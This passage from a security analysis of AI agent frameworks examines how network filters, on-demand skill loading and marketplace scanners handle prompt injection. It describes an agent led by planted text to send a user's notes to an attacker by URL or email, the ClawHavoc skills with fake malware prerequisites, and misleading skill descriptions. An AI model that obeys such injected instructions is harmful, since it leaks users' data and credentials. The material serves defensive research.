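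1. It asks the metadata address for the server's cloud credentials.
2. It requests a page from the attacker's public website, with text from the notes in the URL.
3. It emails the notes to the attacker through a mail service that she has permitted.

The table applies only to requests that each framework's filter covers: those from the fetching tool or an email tool in OpenClaw, a WebAssembly tool in IronClaw, and any program in NemoClaw's container.

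| Request | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata address | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attacker's site, secret in URL | Goes through | Stopped | Stopped unless the operator has opened access to the site |
| Permitted email service | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

All three designs block the metadata request, but for different reasons. OpenClaw blocks it because the address is link-local. IronClaw blocks it because it matches no allowlist entry, and would also reject it for being unencrypted. NemoClaw blocks the address regardless of what the policy lists. If the agent used a shell command instead, the request would bypass OpenClaw's fetch filter, but NemoClaw would still block it.

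The second request gets past OpenClaw because the attacker's site has an ordinary public address. The attacker does not need to send anything useful back, since the secret arrives with the request and appears in the site's log. Restricting the agent to GET requests would not help, because a GET request still sends the URL containing the secret. Both allowlists block the request unless they include the attacker's site.

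IronClaw also limits which secrets a sandboxed tool could put in a URL. In its *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface*, from version 0.4.0, the tool never receives passwords or access keys, because the host program adds them to permitted requests. This protects the key to the user's mail account but not the notes, which the model has read and can pass to a tool as ordinary text.

None of the designs blocks the harmful email, because the user has permitted the mail service. The filters check the service's address, but the attacker's address is inside the message. NemoClaw can inspect methods and paths, so an operator could make the mail service read-only. The agent could then search the user's inbox but not send anything, including the replies she wants. Blocking only the harmful email would require checking recipients, a kind of filtering that Pirch and colleagues recommend for messaging apps.

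Blocking a request leaves the hidden passage in the model's context. The model usually receives an error and may then try to follow the passage another way, for example by using the email service when it can't reach the attacker's site. The injection can also do damage without any network request, for example by making the model delete the user's files or give the user a false summary.

### SSRF flaws in the frameworks

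A filter protects only the code that calls it. Agent frameworks fetch URLs in many places, including chat extensions, image tools and attachment handlers, and developers have to remember to call the filter in each one.

A well-documented example is the OpenClaw vulnerability publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-26322. According to MITRE's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026), the tool for managing the gateway accepted a URL for the gateway it should contact. Before version 2026.2.14, some calls passed that URL along unchecked, so OpenClaw could try to connect to a local service, a private network address or the metadata address.

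The record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.6 out of 10, which is high, but the danger it describes is narrower than the score might suggest. An attacker must be able to invoke the tool, and typical installations allow only authenticated operators and trusted automation to do so. The tool opens a WebSocket, a two-way connection that many internal services do not support, so the attempt usually ends in an error or timeout. An attacker who could see the errors might learn which internal machines were reachable, but could go further only if a target accepted WebSocket connections. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of 20 February 2026.

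A prompt injection might give an attacker the missing access, because a model with this tool chooses the tool's arguments. Since the fix, OpenClaw accepts only the local gateway on its configured port or the remote gateway the operator has set up.

OpenClaw has confirmed this flaw. The CVE record links to the project's advisory, which it marks as confirmation, and to the code change and release that fixed the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) cites the same advisory.

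Other OpenClaw advisories also describe unprotected routes. GitLab lists SSRF flaws in the image tool, in two functions of the Feishu extension, and in an optional extension for the messaging network Tlon. Before version 2026.2.2, the code that downloaded attachments could fetch an internal URL and send the result out as an attachment in a single operation. This made the flaw more useful to an attacker than a bare connection attempt.

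The browser has also needed fixes. In April, OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026) reported that the default browser policy had allowed navigation to private networks. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) reported that, under the stricter policy, some browser actions could open a private page after the initial check and a later command could read it.

The evidence that SSRF is common across frameworks is weaker. northecho-dev's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) is a blog post by Christopher Lusk, who describes himself as relatively new to security research. He checked whether each security rule in a framework's code applied at every entry point that handled the same data. He filed 18 advisories and found SSRF more often than any other type of bug, but gives no count. Maintainers accepted and patched six, and closed two as disputed or intended behavior. Seven were still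 under disclosure, which leaves three unexplained.

Lusk does not link his totals to specific project advisories, so outsiders cannot confirm the ranking from the projects' records. His post is dated April 2025, seven months before OpenClaw appeared, which may be a mistake for 2026. OpenClaw's published advisories do contain several cases of the error he describes, in which one route has a check and a parallel route lacks it. These cases make his finding plausible for OpenClaw, but they are weak evidence of how often SSRF occurs in the other eight frameworks.

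He found no reportable bugs in IronClaw or in CrewAI, another agent framework, and partly credits IronClaw's use of Rust. Rust prevents many memory errors, but a developer can forget to check a URL in any language. IronClaw's rule that sandboxed tools start with no network access seems a better explanation for the absence of SSRF, because a request fails if the developer forgets to allow it.

### What an allowlist costs on the open web

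An allowlist takes little effort to set up when the agent's destinations are known in advance. An agent that copies invoices from one mailbox into one accounting service needs two entries. IronClaw's design suits this kind of work because each tool can have its own short list.

Allowlists hinder an agent much more when it researches unfamiliar subjects. If a user asks for a comparison of heat pumps, the useful pages may be on manufacturers' sites, local news sites and small forums that nobody added to the list. Under NemoClaw's Balanced tier, the agent can query a search service and receive links, but it cannot open most of the pages without approval.

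Approving sites one at a time restores access slowly. The approval prompt shows the host, the port and the program making the request, which gives the operator little information for judging a site. A small site with a useful review may look just like one that an attacker registered to collect stolen notes. An approved host also stays reachable until the operator removes it or recreates the sandbox, which is risky if the host serves files from many unrelated people.

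Shared domains cause a similar problem for wildcard rules. OpenClaw's optional Microsoft Teams extension could retry a failed download with an access token attached, and its default list of download domains included some that many organizations share. The token could evidently have gone to another customer's server under a permitted domain.

Permitting a service that fetches any URL for the agent can reduce the number of approvals, but it can also undo much of the protection an allowlist gives. For example, NemoClaw's preset for the search service Tavily lets the agent submit URLs for text extraction. The agent connects only to Tavily, which is on the allowlist. But if Tavily then requests the page from an attacker's site, a secret in the URL would presumably reach the attacker.

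Blocking known malicious sites keeps the rest of the web open, but an attacker can register a new domain that is on no blocklist.

NVIDIA has since added a fourth tier, called Personal, that removes most of the restriction. It appears in the December documentation but not on the June 2026 page, which lists three tiers. In the Personal tier, every program in the sandbox can connect to any public or private address on ports 80 and 443, the usual ports for web traffic. Loopback and link-local addresses remain blocked, so the metadata request still fails. The request to the attacker's site goes through without an approval prompt, and a shell command can reach a router or file server on the user's network. The Personal tier is therefore looser about private addresses than the filter on OpenClaw's own fetching tool.

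NVIDIA recommends the Personal tier only for trusted prompts and data, which is hard to follow when the agent's job is to read pages by strangers. It also makes the more practical recommendation to keep credentials and sensitive data out of the sandbox unless the agent has to use them. A user could give one agent access to the open web but not to her notes, and give a second agent access to the notes but restrict its network access to a short allowlist. This would protect the notes from text planted in a page that the first agent reads, provided that the first agent cannot pass the text to the second. It would not help with a task that needs both the notes and the open web, such as checking the user's private travel plans against current hotel prices.

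## Skills loaded only when needed

On-demand loading means showing the model only a skill's name and description until a task requires the full text. OpenClaw and many other frameworks work this way. Anthropic, which designed the skill format, calls this approach progressive disclosure.

On-demand loading can reduce prompt-injection risk by keeping a malicious skill's instructions out of most tasks. It doesn't stop a user from installing a malicious skill, restrict what the model does after loading one, or help the model resist instructions it has already read.

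### The three stages of loading

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, according to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. OpenClaw follows the same format, whose *Specification* divides loading into three stages:

1. At startup, the framework loads the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each.
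2. When the model selects a skill, it reads the body of SKILL.md, for which the recommended limit is 5,000 tokens.
3. The model opens reference documents or runs scripts from the skill's folder only when the task requires them.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a skill for PDF files. When a user asks the agent to fill in a form, the model recognizes the skill from its description and reads SKILL.md. SKILL.md points to a second file about forms, which the model also reads. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form's fields. The model can run this script without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

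OpenClaw leaves the choice of skill to the model. *OpenClaw 深度解析(八)*, part of a developer's series on the framework's source code, quotes the system prompt's instruction to scan the skill descriptions before replying and, if exactly one skill clearly applies, to read and follow it. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillGuard* that skill systems often rely on a prompt like this instead of a dedicated loader that enforces rules.

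### A way to save context

The designers say they load skills only when needed to save context. The specification recommends structuring skills for "efficient use of context", and Anthropic calls progressive disclosure the principle that makes skills flexible and scalable. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, from version 2026.5.7, similarly says that the list keeps the base prompt small.

Anthropic does not present on-demand loading as a defense. In the security section of its post, it warns that malicious skills can direct the model to leak data or take unintended actions, and it recommends installing skills from trusted sources and auditing any others before use. Any protection from on-demand loading is therefore a side effect, and developers may change the design for efficiency without considering security.

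Even the token savings depend on the skill. *Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) compared ways of loading a single skill in parts. On 1,400 question-answering tasks, a hybrid method cut input tokens by 27.4%, but a version that strongly encouraged the model to load extra sections increased them by 48.4%. On 42 simulated household tasks, input tokens fell by 12.6%, but the total saving was small because the model's outputs were longer. The skills for those tasks were short and the model needed them repeatedly, so there was little to leave out.

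### What OpenClaw loads when a session starts

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (April 2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, describe a different design, in which OpenClaw loads skills into the context through SKILL.md files at session start and adds "loaded skill instructions" before each call to the model. If OpenClaw loaded complete files this way, a single malicious skill would reach the model in every session.

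OpenClaw's documentation contradicts that reading for versions from before and after the paper.

| Version or date | What the system prompt contains | How the model gets the full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.8 | An instruction to load skills on demand | File-reading tool |
| 9 January 2026 | A list of names, descriptions and file locations | File-reading tool |
| 2026.5.7 | The same kind of list | File-reading tool |
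| 24 November 2026 | The same kind of list, shortened if it is too long | File-reading tool or a dedicated skill reader |

OpenClaw's *System Prompt* (2026) states that, in the first of these versions, "Skills are not auto-injected." According to the edit history in OpenClaw (2026), the list of available skills dates from the following day. The source code quoted in the developer series also contains an instruction for the model to read the one skill that applies, which would have little purpose if the full text were already loaded.

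OpenClaw therefore loads skill names and descriptions at the start of a session and loads the bodies later. The paper's wording may stem from the gateway processing skill files at the start to build the list. The paper's claim that the agent treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions is still correct.

A user can also choose skills directly. As of November, OpenClaw's *Skills* describes how a user can name up to eight skills in a message, and OpenClaw then instructs the model to read each one before acting.

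### An example with 50 skills

Suppose a user has installed 50 skills, each with a 60-token description and a 2,000-token body, and one of the bodies contains malicious instructions. Each task starts a new session and requires exactly one skill. Every skill is equally likely to be the right one, and the model always chooses correctly.

With full loading, the context contains all the descriptions and all the bodies:

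50 × (60 + 2,000) = 103,000 tokens

With on-demand loading, it contains all the descriptions and one body:

50 × 60 + 2,000 = 5,000 tokens

This is a reduction of about 95%. (OpenClaw's real list would be somewhat longer. OpenClaw's *Skills* (2026), from January, puts the formatting at about 24 tokens per skill, or 1,200 for 50 skills, before counting names and file locations.)

The model's exposure to the malicious body falls even further, from every task under full loading to 1 task in 50 under on-demand loading.

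An attacker who wants to steal a password needs only one success, so even a small share of tasks can matter. If the model reads the malicious body in 2% of tasks, the chance that it has done so at least once is about 51% after 35 tasks (1 − 0.98³⁵) and about 87% after 100.

Long sessions also increase exposure, because a skill body, once read, can stay in the context for later tasks. If the user completes ten tasks in one session and nothing removes old text, the malicious body is present in about 10% of tasks on average, five times the original figure.

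The attack success rate is *q* × *p*, where *q* is the share of tasks in which the model reads the malicious body and *p* is the share of those tasks in which it carries out the attacker's instructions. If *p* is 50% under both methods, the attack success rate is 50% with full loading and 1% with on-demand loading.

The value of *p* could well differ between the methods. A model may overlook one malicious passage among 50 skill bodies, but be more likely to obey it in the only skill it has just chosen to follow. Even if the model always obeyed the malicious skill after selecting it, on-demand loading would give a 2% attack success rate in this example, so full loading would be safer only if *p* under full loading were below 2%.

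### Misleading skill descriptions

The 2% figure assumes that the malicious skill has an honest description, but its author can write one that seems to fit almost any request. The table shows the result if the model still chooses one skill per task but this description leads it to choose the malicious one for some or all tasks.

| Loading method and description | Tokens loaded | Tasks exposing the model to the malicious body |
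|---|---|---|
| Full loading | 103,000 | 100% |
| On demand, honest description | 5,000 | 2% |
| On demand, description wins half of all tasks | 5,000 | 50% |
| On demand, description wins every task | 5,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the protection is gone but the token savings remain, so a developer who monitors only token use would see no sign of a problem.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill partly by its applicability condition, a function *C* that returns 1 if the skill suits the current situation and goal and 0 if it does not. The weakness is that, in the Agent Skills format, the model estimates *C* largely from a description written by the skill's own author. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) adds that once the model has selected a skill, there is little further checking of why it did so.

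*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tested this kind of manipulation by adding promotional wording to skill descriptions without changing what the skills did. Some additions urged the agent to prefer the skill, while others advertised frequent updates or vouched for its security. A language model then generated requests that would naturally call for each skill. This setup can show whether the wording helps a skill beat its competitors on relevant tasks. It is less informative about whether the wording can get a skill chosen for unrelated tasks, which the last row of the table assumes.

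Honest authors also have a reason to exaggerate, since they want agents to use their skills. A broad description is therefore weak evidence of malice, and rejecting every skill that has one would remove legitimate general-purpose skills.

A malicious skill can also replace a trusted one by using the same name. OpenClaw gives a skill in the agent's workspace priority over a skill of the same name that came with the framework, and its install command puts new skills in the workspace by default. OpenClaw warns about the replacement but still uses the new skill. The model could then make a sensible choice from the list and still open the attacker's file.

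When the skill list exceeds its size limit, OpenClaw shortens the descriptions, then drops them, and may leave some skills out altogether. The model can search for the missing skills, and the search covers names, descriptions and part of each skill's body. An attacker could therefore put common search terms in a skill's body to make the skill appear more often, even before the model has read it.

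### What on-demand loading leaves exposed

The model reads every listed description before it selects a skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) identifies three places where a skill can contain malicious content: the metadata, the instructions and the scripts. On-demand loading delays the instructions and scripts but not the metadata, which includes the description. A 60-token description is long enough to hold a short injected instruction, and in the 50-skill example the model would read that instruction in every task under either loading method.

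OpenClaw's `disable-model-invocation` setting removes a skill from the model's normal list, but the user can still call the skill by name. On ordinary tasks, the model then doesn't see the skill's description, which could be misleading or contain a hidden instruction. However, the setting is in the skill's own SKILL.md file, so the user has to add it if the skill's author did not. The user also has to remember to call the skill when it is useful.

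Once the model has selected a skill, the skill can direct the agent to use any of its tools. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that a skill's instructions may tell the agent to run bundled scripts or call other tools with the agent's own privileges. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which a malicious skill ran working ransomware. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without another prompt. The skill would do less damage in a sandbox, but that protection comes from the environment, not from loading skills only when needed.

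Loading scripts late also has a disadvantage, because a model that runs a script without reading it has no chance to detect malicious code. Reading the script first would use more tokens and would not guarantee detection.

OpenClaw also makes some secrets available before the model selects a skill. Users can store an access key for a skill in the configuration. At the start of a run, OpenClaw puts the keys for all eligible skills into the host process's environment, where they remain until the run ends. If a command launched by a malicious skill inherited that environment, it could presumably read another skill's key. OpenClaw does not pass these keys into a sandbox.

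Loading a malicious skill once can also have a permanent effect if its text leads the agent to write to its long-term memory or standing instructions. In version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw normally inserted both into the context on every turn. By November, OpenClaw also let agents save their own new skills, which take effect immediately. OpenClaw announces each change and keeps the previous version, so a user who notices the announcement can undo the change.

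Plugins bypass on-demand loading because the gateway can run their code at startup, before any user has sent a message. A plugin may include skills that load on demand, but this doesn't restrict the plugin's own code.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of on-demand loading on attack success. The arithmetic above shows how on-demand loading could help, but it depends on assumptions about selection and obedience that researchers would have to measure.

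The closest study is *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), which compares full and on-demand loading by retrieval success, token use and response time. Each trial gives the agent a subject, such as travel, and asks for an activation code that appears only in the body of the relevant skill, so the model can answer correctly only if that body has entered its context. The researchers fill larger libraries with distractor skills from 12 subject areas and run 72 trials for each combination of library size and loading method. None of the three measures concerns attacks.

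A similar setup could test security. Researchers would keep the model, framework version, tasks, tools and permissions the same, and change only the loading method. One skill would carry an instruction to perform a harmless, detectable action, such as creating a marked file in a sandbox. They would test that skill with an honest description and with an overbroad one, and record four results:

- how often the malicious body enters the context
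- how often the model obeys it when it does
- the overall attack success rate
- the share of legitimate tasks completed

The test would also need to control for context length. In the 50-skill example, full loading adds 98,000 tokens, and a longer context might by itself change how well the model detects or follows an instruction. A third group of trials could load skills on demand and add 98,000 tokens of harmless text. If its results were similar to those of the ordinary on-demand group, the extra length would probably not explain the difference between on-demand and full loading.

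Such a study needs many trials because the model would rarely open the malicious skill. If the researchers spread 1,000 tasks evenly over 50 skills, the malicious one would be the right choice in only about 20. They could better estimate how often the model obeys that skill by running additional trials in which the model has already opened it. They should report those trials separately, because combining them with the others would exaggerate the attack success rate.

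### Permissions for each skill

Researchers have proposed per-skill permissions to limit what a skill can do after the model selects it. A skill for summarizing spreadsheets might be allowed to read files in one folder but not use the network. If its body contained an instruction to upload a password, the framework would block the upload even if the model tried to follow it.

The Agent Skills format has only a weak version of this. Its optional `allowed-tools` field lets an author list tools, such as file reading or particular shell commands. Willison (2025), who calls the specification "quite heavily under-specified", points out that the field is experimental and that support may vary between agents. Li and colleagues similarly object that the specification does not require a framework to enforce what a skill declares. They contrast this with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI closed in 2024.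 Those plugins could perform only the operations they had declared, and their code ran on the provider's servers.

OpenClaw lets users choose which skills each agent can see, but not set permissions for each skill. According to its documentation, the list of permitted skills "is not a host shell authorization boundary", so an agent with shell access still needs command restrictions or a sandbox. Users can approximate per-skill permissions by assigning a risky skill to a separate agent with few tools, though this adds another agent to maintain.

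Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard goes further. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file listing the permissions it needs. SkillGuard checks each tool call against the session's current permissions before it runs, and denies any call that isn't authorized. For sensitive actions, the user can approve once, approve for the session or refuse. Before the agent runs a shell command, a separate model works out which permissions the command and any scripts it refers to would need.

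Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex CLI on SkillInject, a set of attacks hidden in skill files. The attack success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for instructions that blended in with the skill's purpose, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. Completion of legitimate tasks held steady on Gemini CLI and Claude Code and fell slightly on Codex CLI. SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average, which would offset some of the tokens that on-demand loading saves.

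About one attack in five still succeeded. Pan and colleagues' error analysis points to overly coarse permissions, and they suggest narrower allowlists for some high-risk permissions. A general network permission, for example, covers both a weather service and an attacker's server. But narrower permissions may mean more approval prompts, and users who see many prompts may stop reading them.

The skill's author writes the manifest as well as the description, so a malicious author can request broad permissions and hope that the user accepts them. But a manifest does give the user or a marketplace a specific request to examine before installation, which a skill without one does not.

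It is also hard to tell which skill caused a tool call, because the model may have read several skills by then and the call does not show which one influenced it. If the framework checks the call against all permissions granted in the session, a malicious skill might use a permission the user granted to another skill. Starting a new session for each task would reduce this risk and clear out skill bodies left over from earlier tasks.

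## Scanning skills before installation: the case of ClawHub

A scanner inspects a skill for malicious or risky content, before or after a user installs it, to keep malicious skills out. Unlike SkillGuard's permissions, it does not limit what a wrongly cleared skill can do.

ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill marketplace, offers unusually good evidence on how well scanning skills before installation works. Attackers uploaded many malicious skills before the marketplace had a scanner, and researchers kept checking it after it added one.

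### The ClawHavoc campaign

According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and had nearly 50,000 by April. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven accounts began uploading malicious skills in bulk, including 386 on the first day.

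The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign.

Those 335 skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers, updaters and similar tools. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that claimed the skill needed a helper program. The helper was malware, and on Macs it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent out Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

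The attack is ordinary malware with a skill as bait if the user follows the false setup steps herself, but it is also prompt injection if the agent follows them.

The other six skills worked differently. Two hid a backdoor inside working search code, so normal use gave the attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which holds access keys for AI services, to an outside address.

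ClawHub's maintainers removed many of the skills by hand and added a way for users to report others. A skill disappears from view after three different users report it. This depends on people noticing the problem, often after they have installed the skill. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. (Some of those downloads may have come from researchers and automated tools, so the figure is not a count of victims.)

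### Why the published counts differ

Articles about ClawHub often cite either 341 or 1,184 malicious skills. Both counts are credible, but they measure different things.

| Date (2026) | What the researchers examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | All 2,857 skills then available | 341 |
| 5 February | ClawHub's historical repository, including removed packages | 1,184 |
| 16 February | The marketplace as it grew to over 10,700 skills | 824 |

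The first and third counts are Koi's, and the second is Antiy's. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later one mainly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already deleted. Antiy's timeline also roughly matches Koi's first count, with 386 skills uploaded on 31 January and 341 reported by Koi the next day. The two companies therefore seem to agree broadly on which skills were malicious.

Koi's first audit found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time were malicious, or about 12%. Dividing 1,184 malicious skills by the 3,498 skills left after the cleanup would wrongly give a share of about a third, because most of the 1,184 were no longer on the marketplace.

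The totals also depend on whether the skills counted are malicious or merely insecure. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of language-model risks, identified 49 as likely malicious. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported an analysis in which 283 of 3,984 skills had critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys. Those skills were insecure but not necessarily malicious, since a careless author can leak a key without meaning harm.

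Koi and Antiy sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers. But Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so other researchers can check its claim.

### The VirusTotal pipeline

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. A newly published skill goes through these steps:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive in a fixed way, so identical contents always produce an identical archive.
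2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the archive, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the contents changes.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analyzed the same archive with its Code Insight feature, ClawHub receives that verdict immediately.
4. If there is no such verdict, ClawHub uploads the whole archive for a new scan.
5. Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, reads SKILL.md and the scripts and resources it refers to. It then summarizes what the skill does, such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data.
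6. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.

A skill marked suspicious stays available with a warning, which protects only users who see it and act on it. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily.

The hash lookup avoids repeat scans only for exact copies of an archive. Because the archive includes information about the publisher, an unchanged skill uploaded from a new account would presumably get a new hash and need a new scan.

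Code Insight matters more against a campaign like ClawHavoc, in which the skill contained only text and the malware was on an outside server. In VirusTotal's (2026) analysis, 16 security engines detected the final program from one such skill as malicious, but a search for known malware in the skill's archive would have found nothing. A model that reads SKILL.md can at least detect the instruction to download and run something.

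OpenClaw's maintainers described the scanning as "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. They warned that a skill can use ordinary language, which matches no virus signature, to direct an agent to do harm, and that a carefully written injection will not appear in a threat database.

### Malicious skills found after the pipeline began

Later findings supported the warning. In June 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. The team studied the marketplace from February to May, when both VirusTotal and a second check called ClawScan were screening skills.

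Two of the five posed as assistants for TradingView, a financial charting service, and delivered programs that steal data from Macs. They used the same kind of false prerequisite as the original campaign. Until mid-May, one had a passing verdict from ClawHub's automated audit and the other had no verdict. This is the most troubling of Unit 42's findings because the attackers reused a method that researchers had publicly described more than three months earlier.

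A third skill carried the original campaign's malware and exploited a limit on what many scanners will process. Another security company had disclosed the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two did not need conventional malware. One gave financial advice that always included links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to raise the price of a token that the operator had bought cheaply. A malware scanner has little to detect in either, because the harm comes from the purpose of the instructions.

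After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the publishers' accounts. The five cases prove that screening can fail, but not how often, since nobody knows how many malicious skills the pipeline stopped or how many Unit 42 missed. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. ClawHub's audit pages now include results from SkillSpector, NVIDIA's open-source scanner.

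### What each kind of scanner can see

SkillSpector and Cisco's Skill Scanner are both open source. According to *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, a third-party guide, each combines pattern rules, analysis of code structure and an optional review by a language model.

**Pattern rules** search files for known signs of an attack, such as a suspicious phrase or a command that downloads and runs a program. They are fast, take little compute, and give the same result each time. They match text regardless of its purpose, so a skill that quotes an injected instruction to warn the agent about it may trigger the same rule as an attack.

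**Data-flow analysis** follows information through code, so it can connect a line that reads a password file to a later line that sends a web request, even if each looks harmless alone. It works only on programming languages the analyzer supports. According to Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, the tool's standard scan traces data through chains of shell commands, and an optional analyzer does the same for Python files. Neither method traces instructions written in English.

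**A model used as a judge** reads SKILL.md and the scripts together and assesses whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. It is the only one of these methods that can directly assess plain-language instructions. The results can vary between runs, so Cisco's scanner can repeat the review and keep the findings that appear in most runs. An attacker can try to influence the verdict through the text the judge reads. Using a model also raises privacy concerns. ClawHub's *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, an audit page for a skill that runs this scanner, advises users to enable the model only for content they may send to an outside service.

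**Running the skill in isolation** shows what it does during a test. A tester gives an agent a task that calls for the skill and records which files the skill opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes. This makes disguised code easier to catch, because the code must still act to do harm. But the test can miss a skill that does harm only on a later date or when it finds a cryptocurrency wallet.

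The table applies these methods to three of the ClawHub skills. The entries are expectations based on how each method works, not test results.

| Method | False prerequisite in SKILL.md | Backdoor in a Python script | Instruction to bias financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Visible if a rule covers the wording or command | Visible if a rule covers the command | Probably missed |
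| Data-flow analysis | Probably missed | Probably visible | Missed |
| Model as judge | Probably visible | Probably visible | Sometimes visible |
| Running in isolation | Visible if the test agent follows the step | Visible if the test reaches that code | Visible only if someone evaluates the advice |

Cisco warns that its scanner cannot certify a skill as secure, and that a scan with no findings means only that the scanner detected no known threat patterns.

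### How MalSkillBench tested the scanners

*MalSkillBench*, a benchmark from June 2026, provides the broadest comparison of skill scanners. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones.

The researchers gathered 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, and recovered some deleted ones from old versions of code repositories. Two reviewers confirmed each one. The set is narrow enough that a scanner could score well on it by recognizing one campaign. Of the skills, 86.3% relied on a false prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. Only 12 mainly attacked the agent's own goals or instructions.

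To cover other attacks, the researchers had a modified version of Qwen3.5-35B write malicious skills disguised as legitimate ones. The model's tendency to refuse had been removed. The skills covered 108 combinations of attack route, harmful behavior and hiding place. The malicious content could be in code, in written instructions, or split between the two.

Each generated skill then had to pass a test in a sandbox. The researchers gave a coding agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose and recorded its activity for up to six minutes. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The other 27 malicious skills came from the test suites of existing scanners.

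Recorded activity usually confirmed the harm from code. Injected instructions often left no such record, so GPT-5.4-mini judged the agent's response instead. A skill passed if the agent either obeyed the injection or recognized and refused it, so some of the injection samples may never have worked on an agent. The samples are still useful for testing scanners, which should flag an attempted attack, but they provide little evidence about whether attacks succeed.

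### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of the 3,944 malicious skills that a scanner flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 4,000 harmless skills that it flagged. Some tools appear twice because the researchers tested them with and without a language model.

| Scanner | Main method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
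| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Model | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Multiple engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
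| Panguard Skill Auditor, static | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

No scanner combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. Adding a model to Cisco's scanner raised detection from 35.6% to 92.7% but almost quadrupled the false alarms. Many harmless skills install helper programs, run shell commands or ask for access keys, so a model that looks for those actions will often flag these skills.

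Most scanners detected malicious code more reliably than injected instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code, 74.8% of those with malicious instructions, and 35.8% of those designed to insert biased or false content into the agent's answers.

In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's full scanner detected 97.6% of injection attacks, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner also "collapses" on them. The scanner's weakness is that it flagged 937 harmless skills.

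VirusTotal's results depend heavily on the test set. It detected 87.9% of the 703 real skills but only 21.6% of the whole benchmark. Most of the real skills deliver known malware, which VirusTotal detects well, but it caught only 3 of the 33 that mainly stole passwords or keys. Many of the real skills were also found through public reports, so antivirus companies had time to add them to their databases.

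Neither figure necessarily measures ClawHub's pipeline. The benchmark lists VirusTotal as a multi-engine scan, which may not include Code Insight, the VirusTotal feature that reads a skill's instructions.

VirusTotal's measured false-alarm rate is probably too low. The harmless skills in the sample were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, and all had passed the marketplace's screening, which included VirusTotal. Harmless skills that VirusTotal wrongly blocked would therefore have been missing from the sample. But the researchers treated popularity and a passed screening as evidence that a skill was harmless, so a few of the apparent false alarms could be correct detections.

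Combining the strongest skill scanners with general software scanners and prompt-injection detectors, including some designed to read content during a task, did not solve the problem. Requiring three tools to agree cut false alarms to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but also cut detection to about 36%.

### One operator's test of SkillSpector

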